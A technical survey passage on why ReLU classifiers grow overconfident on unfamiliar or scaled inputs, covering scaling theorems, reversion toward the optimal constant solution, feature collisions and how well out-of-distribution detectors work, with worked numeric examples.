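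In this network, confidence only rises along a ray and the leading class never changes. Neither is guaranteed in a network with offsets. In the enlarged network, a fourth unit, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, adds 20 times its output to the logit of class 3. Along the ray through (1, −0.5), this unit switches on at $\alpha = 6$, when the network is already almost certain of class 1. The logit of class 3 is then $10\alpha - 60$, against $3\alpha$ for class 1. The two logits are equal near $\alpha = 8.6$, where confidence drops to 50%, and at (10, −5) the network gives class 3 a probability of 99.995%. Although the two networks agree on every training example, they become certain of different classes along this ray.

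### Why a temperature does not help

A common correction for overconfidence divides all logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. But it divides every logit's growth rate by the same $T$, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others still grows without bound, and confidence still approaches 1.

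In the three-unit network, dividing the logits by 10 has the same effect as dividing the input by 10, so the 99.999% confidence previously found at (4, −2) now occurs at (40, −20). Confidence at the centre of the training cluster falls from 90.9% to 40.3%. The correction therefore lowers confidence on familiar inputs but does not prevent near-certainty on inputs far enough away. Scaling up an input has the same effect as lowering the softmax temperature. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* makes a similar observation about the last hidden layer, where the length of the feature vector multiplies every logit and so acts as an inverse temperature.

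Hein and colleagues point out that declining to answer when confidence is low also fails, because confidence is high far enough along the ray.

### Radial basis functions

Classifiers can be built to behave in the opposite way. A radial basis function network computes its logits from distances to the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

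Each example contributes a bump centred on itself, with a width set by $\gamma$ and a height $c_{kl}$ for class $k$. Far from all the examples every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues put a number on "far". Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example, and let $C$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed differences $\sum_l |c_{jl} - c_{kl}|$. No two logits can then differ by more than $C e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and every class probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ as soon as

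$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{C}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

For comparison with the three-unit network, we use a radial basis function network with $\gamma = 1$ and one bump of height 3 at each of the three cluster centres, for that cluster's class only. Its confidence at (1, −0.5) is 89%, about the same as before. Here $C = 6$, so each probability is within 0.01 of one third at any point more than about 2.3 from all three centres. At (4, −2), which is 3.4 from the nearest centre, the radial basis function network gives its top class 33.3%, compared with 99.999% for the ReLU network.

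The two networks differ because the gaps between logits shrink with distance in one and grow in the other. Keeping the logits finite would not be enough, as the sigmoid case showed.

ReLU layers are not the whole cause either, since changing what follows them can change the result. Hein and colleagues called a comparable guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, offers one kind of answer. It relies on a theorem that starts from the same fact, that a ray eventually stays in one region, so the network's outputs still grow linearly without bound. Where softmax would compare these outputs with each other, the model computes the density of its fitted distribution at that point. If the rows of $V$ are linearly independent and the density is smooth enough, scaling up almost any input drives the density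 to zero, and with it the model's estimate of the evidence for its prediction.

### How far an input has to be scaled

The theorem guarantees that a large enough scaling factor exists but doesn't limit its size. Hein and colleagues measured the required factor in their 2018 experiments. For images of uniform random noise, they searched for the smallest factor of at least 1 at which an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence, and recorded the median over 10,000 trials. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the permitted maximum, so they also forced those values back into the valid range and counted how many images still received more than 95% confidence.

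| Training images | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Still above 95% in the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |

These factors are small. Making the input 1.5 times as bright was enough to make a digit classifier highly confident. A training method designed to lower confidence on noise raised the factor in most cases but did not eliminate the effect.

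The last column is harder to interpret because the theorem doesn't cover it. Forcing an image back into range lowers every pixel value above the maximum to the maximum, so the image no longer lies on its ray. In a uniform noise image, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum at a factor of 8.1, and about 96% do at 28.1, leaving a nearly white picture with scattered darker specks. The networks are confident about these valid images, but this is an observation about trained networks that doesn't follow from linear growth. The search also picked each factor for producing high confidence, so the column's percentages don't show how the networks would handle a camera's output.

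### Images and normalisation layers

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. A photograph whose brightest value is half the maximum can be scaled up by at most a factor of two. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* adds that text and audio have bounded ranges too, and that checking whether an input exceeds its range is trivial. It also questions whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as OOD. A network that classifies a very bright 7 as a 7 with 99.9% confidence is correct.

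On this view, the usual two-dimensional illustrations mislead because scaling up a point is the most obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions. In a space of 3,072 pixel values, an input can be unfamiliar in many ways without being large. A house number has the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a truck, so the theorem can't explain the high confidence on house numbers. It is still relevant to images, because some of the measured scaling factors are small.

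Layer normalisation limits the theorem in a different way. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. If the three-unit network normalised its hidden outputs in this way and kept its other weights, the logits along the ray through (1, −0.5) would be 4.2, −2.1 and −2.1 at every distance. Confidence would no longer rise with scaling, but it would be 99.7% all along the ray, and the network could not distinguish (4, −2) from a training example. Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, does not limit the theorem, because at test time it uses averages stored during training and is therefore an affine map.

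*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a general version for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with squared loss. If the network has at least one layer normalisation anywhere, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays within a fixed bound for all inputs. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average output grow indefinitely. Experiments with small networks trained on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola were consistent with this. Outside the training data, the networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off, wherever the layer was placed.

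The bound depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that there is no limit on how large the outputs of a network with layer normalisation can be across all the weight settings that minimise the training loss. Even where the bound holds, a classifier can still be highly confident. Rocha and colleagues leave classifiers out of their account of diverging outputs partly because softmax probabilities cannot diverge, but the logits can, which drives the probability of one class towards 1.

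### Readings, dates and medical tables

The theorem matters most where inputs have no natural maximum, as with laboratory values, sensor readings, sums of money and dates. Usually only one number in such an input is wrong. A small change to the proof covers this case. If an input moves from $x_0$ in a direction $d$, the lead of class $k^*$ over each other class $l$ grows at the rate $(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot d$, and $d$ can be zero for every feature but one.

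Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved the result for scaling a single feature. It requires that $V$ has no zero entries in the final region and that the column for the scaled feature has no repeated values. The second requirement matters because a feature that raises the two leading logits equally can't separate them. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the result to any group of features by showing that the fixed features add a constant to each first-layer total, so they act as part of the offsets of a smaller network whose inputs all grow. In the three-unit network, raising $x_1$ alone takes (1, −0.5) to (4, −0.5), where confidence reaches the same 99.999% as at (4, −2). None of these results apply to categories, such as blood group, because categories have no scale to increase.

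*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested the effect on records from two large intensive-care databases, using networks that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital from 588 features of the first 48 hours. The paper multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the test set, repeated this for a hundred features per factor, and used AUROC to measure how well each model's uncertainty separated the corrupted records from the originals. For most of the networks, AUROC fell as the factor grew, when it should have risen. It dropped well below the 50% of random guessing, which means that these networks were usually more confident on the corrupted records than on the originals. A network with temperature scaling did no better, and with two classes it could not have, because dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't change how confidence ranks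 the inputs.

Two simple models of the data itself, an autoencoder and a form of principal component analysis, did detect the scaled readings. They mostly failed to detect groups of patients that the researchers had left out of training, such as those with epilepsy or thyroid disorders, whose values were not extreme. A test that detects scaling errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, may therefore miss unfamiliar kinds of patients.

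Range checks catch many corrupted readings, but they don't help when a large value is legitimate. Time is the clearest case, since every future date lies outside the training data. Hoffmann and Klein trained networks on brain scans from 2005 to 2008 to sort people into three stages of Alzheimer's disease, with the scan date as one input. For an ordinary ReLU network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 on test scans from the training years, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025. The later sets have only 92 and 11 observations, and the patients had also aged, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the date.

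Their simulation isolates time somewhat better. It used ten disease scores and a network that also took each patient's history into account, and tested the network up to about four and a half years outside a training window of just over a year. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy reached 0.64. Average confidence can exceed average accuracy by at most that gap, so it was no higher than 14% plus 64 points, or 78%. The network was badly overconfident several years out, but on average it was still some way from certainty. These averages suggest a milder result than Hoffmann and Klein's conclusion that the limit is already attained at practical time horizons.

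## Why many unfamiliar inputs lower confidence instead

Most unfamiliar images contain no extreme values, and they often lower a network's confidence. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was less confident on house numbers than on familiar photographs. Hendrycks and Gimpel likewise found lower confidence on noise than on digits, and on scenes than on photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed that these results belong to a wider pattern, in which a network's outputs tend to move towards one fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. That value is close to the best prediction that can be made without using the input.

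### The optimal constant solution

That best answer is the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the training loss when the input plays no part:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

The constant solution depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data, so a CIFAR-10 network's constant solution gives every class 10%. With squared error, it is the average label. With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where the network predicts both a mean and a spread, it is the average label and the spread of labels across the whole training set, which is usually much wider than the spread around any one familiar input.

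Reverting to this value lowers a classifier's confidence only if the training classes are reasonably balanced. If 95% of the scans in a training set come from healthy patients, the constant solution is 95% confidence in "healthy", and a network that reverts to it on a strange scan may be confidently wrong. Reversion also gives no warning in a network trained with squared error. An age estimator that reverts returns the average age. Rocha and colleagues consider this more dangerous in some respects than a diverging output, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion.

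### Measuring strangeness and reversion

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on one dataset of product reviews. The test inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of ImageNet classes, skin images from patients in other countries, and unseen subtypes of known classes. The original labels still applied in every case, so these experiments concern covariate shift, not new classes such as house numbers.

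The OOD score measures how much a test collection differs from the training data. It comes from a second, simpler classifier trained to tell the two apart. For images, this was a linear classifier using features from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. The score is the average probability this classifier gives that inputs from the test collection belong to that collection rather than to the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two apart, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

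For cross-entropy models, they measured the distance from the constant solution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the collection. If $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data, the distance for one input is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{\pi_k}.$$

With ten equally common classes, this measure is zero when every class gets 10% and 2.3 when one class gets 100%. For models trained with squared error, the measure is the mean squared difference instead.

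On average, outputs were closer to the constant solution for collections with higher OOD scores, and this trend held fairly consistently across the losses, architectures and kinds of shift. Single inputs can depart from the trend, and outputs may not reach the constant. The 2018 CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers was still 80%, far above the constant solution's 10%. Confidence can also fall more slowly than accuracy, which makes a network more overconfident even as its confidence drops.

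Both measures have weaknesses that the paper acknowledges. A collection containing only one familiar kind of image would get a high OOD score, although the network would probably classify it well. The distances are comparable only between collections with a similar mix of labels. The text result is also weaker than the others because the OOD reviews included only those the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection may explain some of the apparent reversion.

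As Kang and colleagues rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the spread predicted by the Gaussian models grew. This fits reversion but not the simpler explanation that strange inputs make all of a network's outputs smaller. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a classifier, because logits near zero also give nearly equal probabilities.

### Features that shrink from layer to layer

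Their explanation has two parts. First, the features of familiar inputs entering a layer lie mostly in the few directions to which its weight matrix $W$ responds strongly. OOD features lie partly outside those directions, and the matrix removes most of that part. This reduction accumulates over successive layers until the biases largely determine the output. Second, the output that the biases alone produce is close to the optimal constant solution.

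For example, suppose the three-unit network has a third input, $x_3$, which is zero throughout training and which no hidden unit uses. The point (0, 0, 5) is far from all the training data, but it leaves every hidden unit off. All three logits are therefore zero, and each class gets a probability of 33.3%, which is the constant solution for three equally common classes.

Kang and colleagues checked each step on a small digit classifier and a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the average squared length of $W\phi$, where $\phi$ is the layer's input, fell as they increased the rotation or noise. So did the share of $\phi$ along the main directions of $W$. When they set a late layer's input to zero, the output closely matched the constant solution for both cross-entropy and squared error. The trends also appeared in a ResNet-50 tested on sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet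 classes. Networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither behaved similarly.

Their theorem covers a much simpler setting: deep ReLU networks without biases that separate two classes, with inputs of length at most 1, trained with an exponential loss and infinitesimally small gradient steps. It also assumes that some smaller network can classify every training example by a fixed margin, and that the trained network is deeper and wider than that one. Under these conditions, training favours weight matrices that pass on little more than a single direction of their input. The theorem states that each layer has one such direction, and that if the OOD features at any layer have, on average, only a small component along it, the average size of the final output is at most a constant times the sum of that component and a term that depends on depth.

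The argument so far does not establish whether OOD inputs miss the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they usually do, because training never adjusts the network to such inputs, and their measurements support this. Extending the argument to ordinary classifiers also requires care, because separating ten evenly spread classes takes nine directions, rather than the one that is enough for two classes.

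A separate result applies when one bias is added at the output. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples with the smallest margin. It approximates the constant solution if the two classes appear in the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set, but the result does not guarantee that they do.

### Exceptions and later checks

An earlier workshop version of the paper was titled *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, and the published version describes two failures. In the first, Kang and colleagues altered digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than the originals, yet the network's outputs on them were further from the constant solution and the features were longer in every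 layer. This is expected from the mechanism, since the method adjusts the pixels to suit the network's weights.

The second failure occurred without a search, in a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved toward the constant solution as the images became more blurred, but away from it as they gained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore happen to strengthen a learned feature, and nobody could predict which feature from the noise alone.

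Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied OOD detection with 44 ImageNet models and concluded that OOD inputs do not generally have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. They traced earlier reports of shorter features mostly to simple networks trained for unusually long. In a SwinV2 transformer, feature length varied widely both between and within the familiar classes, so a short feature vector did not by itself indicate an unfamiliar input. Black and single-colour images did often produce short features, as expected for images with so little content. Shrinking features are thus one common route to low confidence, but models without them may still revert by another route.

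Transformers that make predictions from examples supplied with the query may also become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) analyses models for tabular data that use attention to compare each new row with labelled rows. Attention is a weighted average whose weights depend on similarity. The paper argues that if a query resembles none of the labelled rows, the weights become nearly equal, so the features approach the same average for every such query, and the predictions converge too. This assumes that the weights become more equal as the query moves away from the labelled rows. But in the paper's formula, the weights depend exponentially on a product involving the query's encoding, so a longer encoding in the same direction would make them more unequal. The argument also does not cover near-OOD inputs, whose features can stay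 close to familiar ones.

Evidence from language models is less direct. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the squared activation in the last hidden state came from its largest coordinates. The share rose with harder mathematics problems, more wrong answer options, longer contexts and contexts that contradicted what the model had learned. In a small transformer trained from scratch, the pattern emerged during training, and they linked dense activations to familiar inputs. Their measure stays the same if every activation is halved, so it cannot show whether features shrink. The results suggest that unfamiliarity changes the pattern of the features, which also affects confidence.

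### Class directions and missing features

The 2021 paper *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* explains how both the length and the pattern of the features matter. Let $z$ be the feature vector, $w_k$ the output weights of class $k$, and $\theta_k$ the angle between them. Leaving out the biases, which were small in the networks it examined, softmax becomes

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert \cos\theta_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert \cos\theta_j}}.$$

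Confidence is high when the feature vector is long and aligns much more closely with one class's weight vector than with any other's. Two tendencies of trained networks make this combination less likely for OOD inputs.

First, the class directions spread out evenly. The paper proves that, for balanced classes and class averages of fixed length, a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when all the weight vectors have the same length and every pair has $\cos\theta = -1/(K-1)$. For three classes, the angles are 120 degrees. Networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet came reasonably close to this layout, although related classes, such as dog breeds, shared features and so had somewhat smaller angles between them.

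An even layout limits how confident a network can be when the features match no class well. The weight vectors then cancel out, so the cosines between $z$ and the $K$ classes add up to zero. For a given cosine $c$ with the leading class, confidence is highest when all the other classes tie, which gives

$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\frac{K}{K-1}\,s\,c}},$$

where $s$ is the length of the features times the length of a weight vector. With ten classes, $s = 8$ and perfect alignment, the limit is 99.9%. Halving either the length or the cosine reduces it to 90.4%, and halving both reduces it to 50.6%.

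The paper tests whether the layout matters in practice with a small convolutional network trained on three classes of handwritten digits, using pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. In four of the five versions, the output weights stayed frozen in a chosen layout while the rest of the network was trained. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Layout of the class directions | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | AUROC |
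|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | 99.5% | 0.011 | 98.6% |
| Frozen, evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.014 | 98.9% |
| Frozen, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 71.6% |
| Frozen, "stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 69.5% |
| Frozen, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 73.6% |

Accuracy barely changed, but confidence separated digits from clothing far better with the even layout. A confidence threshold catches an OOD input only if the input's features are nearer to a boundary between classes than those of most training examples, and an even layout leaves more room near these boundaries. The uneven layouts also had much higher losses, so ordinary training would be unlikely to produce them. The experiment shows that layout can matter a great deal, but it used only three classes and one OOD dataset, so it doesn't show how much layout contributes in larger networks.

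Deep networks also filter for the features that distinguish the training classes. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to patches that match its weights. An OOD image usually contains few such patches, and they seldom occur in the usual combinations. Its feature vector is therefore often shorter than that of a familiar input, points less clearly towards any class, or both.

The paper tested this filtering on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, which allows $2^{81}$ different images. It drew more than 100 million of them at random and selected the five that the network most confidently classified as each digit. These images were noisy, but all contained recognisable traces of digits. This is a broader test than comparing two image collections, but a random draw covers a negligible part of the possible images and provides little evidence about images that a search would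 find.

### Magnified inputs and bounded images

These findings are consistent with the scaling theorem, which concerns inputs multiplied without limit. In a network without biases, scaling up an input lengthens its feature vector without changing the vector's direction. An unfamiliar photograph that lacks the learned features gets no such increase in length to offset the poor match.

The three-unit network with its unused third input shows both effects. At (0.01, −0.005, 5), the logits are 0.03, 0 and 0, and confidence is 34.0%. Multiplying the input by 100 gives (1, −0.5, 500), where the logits are 3, 0 and 0 and confidence is 90.9%, the same as at the centre of a training cluster. If the inputs were pixel values capped at 5, the second point could not occur.

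The theorem by Kang and colleagues limits input length, so it does not cover magnified inputs. Rocha and colleagues likewise regard divergence and reversion as correct descriptions of different cases, and they attribute reversion in some networks to bounded probabilities, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs. High-dimensional inputs are the main reason, since reversion also occurred without normalisation and a bounded probability can still be 99.9%.

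Keeping outputs within limits is also a weaker property than reversion, because outputs on unfamiliar inputs can stay within those limits without approaching the constant solution. Ziomek and colleagues proved such a limit for networks with layer normalisation. In their 2025 conference paper, they applied these networks to proteins larger than those in the training data and to faces from ethnic groups absent from it.

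### When the fallback is to abstain

Reversion is useful if the constant solution is a safe action. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a model earns +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. On CIFAR-10, any given class is right for 10% of the training images and wrong for the other 90%, so its average reward is

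$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

The constant solution predicts the average reward for each option. Abstaining always earns 0, which is higher than the average for any other option, so it is the best choice under the constant solution. As more noise was added to photographs of cars, the model's predicted rewards moved towards these averages and it abstained more often, although its training had included no noisy images.

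An ordinary classifier instead falls back on its constant solution, which on CIFAR-10 is a probability of 10% for every class. Choosing the most probable class still produces a label, however small that class's lead. Abstaining is never the correct label in training, so the classifier cannot revert to it. Someone has to add a rule to abstain when confidence is low.

On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the reward model and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. The reward model increasingly outperformed the classifier as the images became stranger, and the classifier almost never abstained. With these rewards, naming a class with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - 4(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 80%. A third method, intended as an upper limit, added an abstention threshold to an ordinary classifier and used the OOD test data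 to calibrate its confidence. The reward model came much closer to this limit than the ordinary classifier did.

The comparison did not include an ordinary classifier with an 80% threshold and no access to the OOD data, so it shows that the fallback matters but not that predicting rewards works better than a simple threshold. Kang and colleagues did not claim that their method was the best available.

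The safe fallback also depends on the rewards and the mix of classes. With ten equally common classes, the penalty for a wrong answer must be more than 1/9 of the reward for a right one for always abstaining to beat always naming one class. With the original rewards but one class making up 90% of the training data, always naming that class gives an average reward of 0.5, so the model would revert to naming it. And if an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same features as a known class, its predicted rewards stay close to those of that class and don't favor abstaining.

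## How unfamiliar inputs acquire the features of a known class

A classifier computes its logits from the features alone, so an unfamiliar image with the same features as a photograph of a truck gets the same logits and the same confidence, however different the two images look. Parts of a ReLU network carry out projections in the exact mathematical sense, but none of them finds the training example most like the unfamiliar image.

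### Gates and null spaces

For a given activation pattern, the matrix $\Sigma$ of zeros and ones is a projection, meaning a linear operation that has no further effect when repeated. It keeps the totals of the units that are on and sets the others to zero. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, treat these zeros and ones as gates. ReLU also maps a layer's totals to the closest vector with no negative entries, but the set of such vectors is the same for every network, whatever its training data.

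Weight matrices delete information too. The null space of a matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $z$ for which $Wz = 0$, so $W(x + z) = Wx$ for any input $x$. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the network then cannot distinguish the two inputs. A layer with 3,072 inputs and 256 units has a null space of at least 2,816 dimensions. Multiplying by $W$ is equivalent to projecting the input onto the subspace perpendicular to the null space, then rotating and stretching the result.

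The output layer loses information in the same way. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 computes ten logits from 512 features, so at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. Because softmax uses only the differences between logits, at most nine independent directions can affect the confidence.

An ordinary ReLU network "projects" an unfamiliar input onto the training manifold only by analogy. It does not replace the input with the nearest point on the manifold, because it keeps no examples after training and neither its gates nor its weight matrices measure how far an input is from them. A radial basis function network, by contrast, computes distances to its training examples.

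### Different inputs with identical features

In the three-unit network, $x_2$ has no effect while only unit 1 is on. Every point from (1, −1) to (1, 0) therefore has the same features as the centre of the first training cluster, (1, −0.5), and gets the same 90.9% confidence in class 1.

| Input | Features | Class of the nearest centre | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 90.9% |
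| (1, −0.1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 90.9% |
| (1, −0.9) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 90.9% |
| (4, −2) | (4, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 99.999% |
| (0.5, −2) | (0.5, 0, 1.5) | 1 | 3 | 94.3% |

The network's prediction and confidence can differ from those at the nearest class centre. In every row, the nearest centre is class 1's, where the network predicts class 1 with 90.9% confidence. At (4, −2) it also predicts class 1, but the features are four times as long as at the centre and the confidence is much higher. At (0.5, −2) it predicts class 3 with 94.3% confidence, although the point is 1.6 from the centre of class 1 and 1.8 from the centre of class 3.

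### Feature collisions

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, showed that such sets of matching inputs are a general consequence of ReLU. Take a target input and let $t_i$ be the total of unit $i$ in some layer. Another input $x$ produces exactly the same outputs from that layer if and only if

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = t_i \ \text{ where } t_i > 0, \qquad w_i \cdot x + b_i \le 0 \ \text{ where } t_i \le 0.$$

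Here $x$ is the layer's input, which for the first layer is the image itself. Each unit that is on fixes one linear combination of the input values, while each unit that is off only keeps its combination from exceeding a threshold. If the layer has $d$ inputs and $N_+$ units that are on, with $N_+ < d$, the values of $x$ that produce the same output generally form a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape) of at least $d - N_+$ dimensions. Later layers receive the same values for all of these inputs, so they cannot separate them.

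For the target (1, −0.5), the conditions are $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. With two inputs and one unit on, the polytope has one dimension and is the segment described above. If the network also had a third input that no unit used, the segment would become an infinitely long strip.

Li and colleagues searched for collisions in trained networks by adjusting the pixels of a starting image until the on units had nearly the same totals as for the target, while pushing one chosen off unit as far below zero as possible. Each choice of off unit gave a different corner of an approximate polytope. They first tried this on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, using a picture of a 7 as the target. One search started from the target and another from a different picture, and each produced five corners. They then drew 2,000 random blends of each polytope's five corners.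 The network classified every blend as a 7 with a reported confidence of 1.0, although the images from the second search clearly did not show a 7.

They repeated the search on VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and it again assigned all 2,000 samples from each polytope to the target's class. The corners of these polytopes were 12% to 24% as far apart as two random ImageNet images, but most of the difference was in fine detail that people barely notice. They therefore ran another search that built images only from patches of real photographs. Starting from a picture of a church, they found images that looked different from one another but had nearly the same activations as a picture of a cleaver. VGG-16 classified all the sampled blends of these images as cleavers, with an average confidence of 80%.

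According to Li and colleagues, more training data would not generally remove these polytopes, because they come from the activation function. New data would change the weights, which could move or shrink the polytopes. The argument requires a layer with fewer active units than inputs. A search produced all of these images, so the experiments do not show how often an ordinary unfamiliar photograph would land in such a polytope.

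### Outer regions, empty regions and feature clusters

An unfamiliar input can receive high confidence because it lies in an outer region, because it lies in a bounded region without training examples, or because its features match those of a known class. The enlarged network from earlier sections, whose fourth unit is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, gives an example of each case.

| Event | Input | Features | Distance from the nearest centre's features | Predicted class and confidence |
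|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer region without data | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 0, 1) | 2.4 | 3, over 99.99% |
| Bounded region without data | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.1 | 1, 98.7% |
| Feature cluster of class 1 | (1, −0.9) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, 90.9% |

A confidence threshold would accept (2, 2) and (2, 0.5) more readily than a training example. A detector that compares features with those of the training data could reject both, because their features are far from every cluster. It could not reject (1, −0.9), whose features are identical to those at a training centre. To separate (1, −0.9) from that centre, a detector would need access to the input or to an earlier layer where the two still differed.

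An input's region is a poor guide to whether a detector can find it. The point (1, 0.01) lies in the same bounded region as (2, 0.5), but its features are only 0.01 from those of class 1. An outer region may also contain training examples, as region A of the original network does. An input can move arbitrarily far along a null-space direction of the first layer without changing its features.

### How much detection suffers from feature overlap

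In 2021, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* estimated how much OOD detection suffers from feature overlap and how much from the softmax layer. It trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and tested it on the other four, scored the same inputs in several ways, and compared the AUROCs.

The paper first scored each input by the entropy of its softmax probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. It then multiplied every logit by 0.1 and recomputed the entropy, so that the score could still rank inputs whose top probabilities had all rounded to 100%. This did not raise the AUROC, so the paper attributed no loss to rounding. Next, it replaced the softmax score with an estimate of how common each feature vector was in the training data, and attributed the resulting gain in AUROC to extrapolation in the softmax layer. It attributed the remaining gap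 between the AUROC and 100% to feature overlap.

| Training images | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
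| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

An online copy of this table gives the CIFAR-10 overlap as 0.7, but the AUROC of 89.3% and the average both imply 10.7. Its caption also gives rounding as the main cause of failure, although rounding caused no loss.

On average, overlap lowered AUROC more than extrapolation did. This was true for the three collections of colour photographs, but extrapolation lowered AUROC more for the two collections of simple grey images. AUROC is calculated over pairs of one familiar and one OOD input, so an overlap loss of 7.4 points means that the density score misranked about 7.4% of those pairs, not that 7.4% of OOD inputs had the features of a known class.

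The overlap figure also depends on the density estimate, a mixture of bell-shaped clusters fitted to the training features. If the estimate is poor, its errors count as overlap. The paper reports considerable effort in tuning the mixture, which worked better than the alternative it tried. Even so, 17.5 points is best read as an upper estimate for that network. The extrapolation figure also includes another effect, since some ambiguous familiar images have legitimately low confidence, which makes OOD images harder to pick out. "Extrapolation" here means an unusual position in feature space, which an input can reach without large pixel values, so the figure does not measure the effect described by the scaling theorem.

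The overlap almost vanished in a second experiment, which used an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of five collections (satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers or bean leaves), with the other four again serving as OOD data. The average AUROC was 99.5% for softmax entropy and 100.0% for feature density. Pretraining is a plausible reason, but the architecture and datasets had also changed, and satellite images are easier to tell from pets than CIFAR-10 photographs are from CIFAR-100 ones. *GradPCA* (2025) later found that pretrained features play a crucial role in which detectors succeed.

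### The familiarity hypothesis

Some new objects overlap with known classes and others do not. To explain this, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argued in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on a classifier's logits respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A new object with enough familiar features would therefore go undetected.

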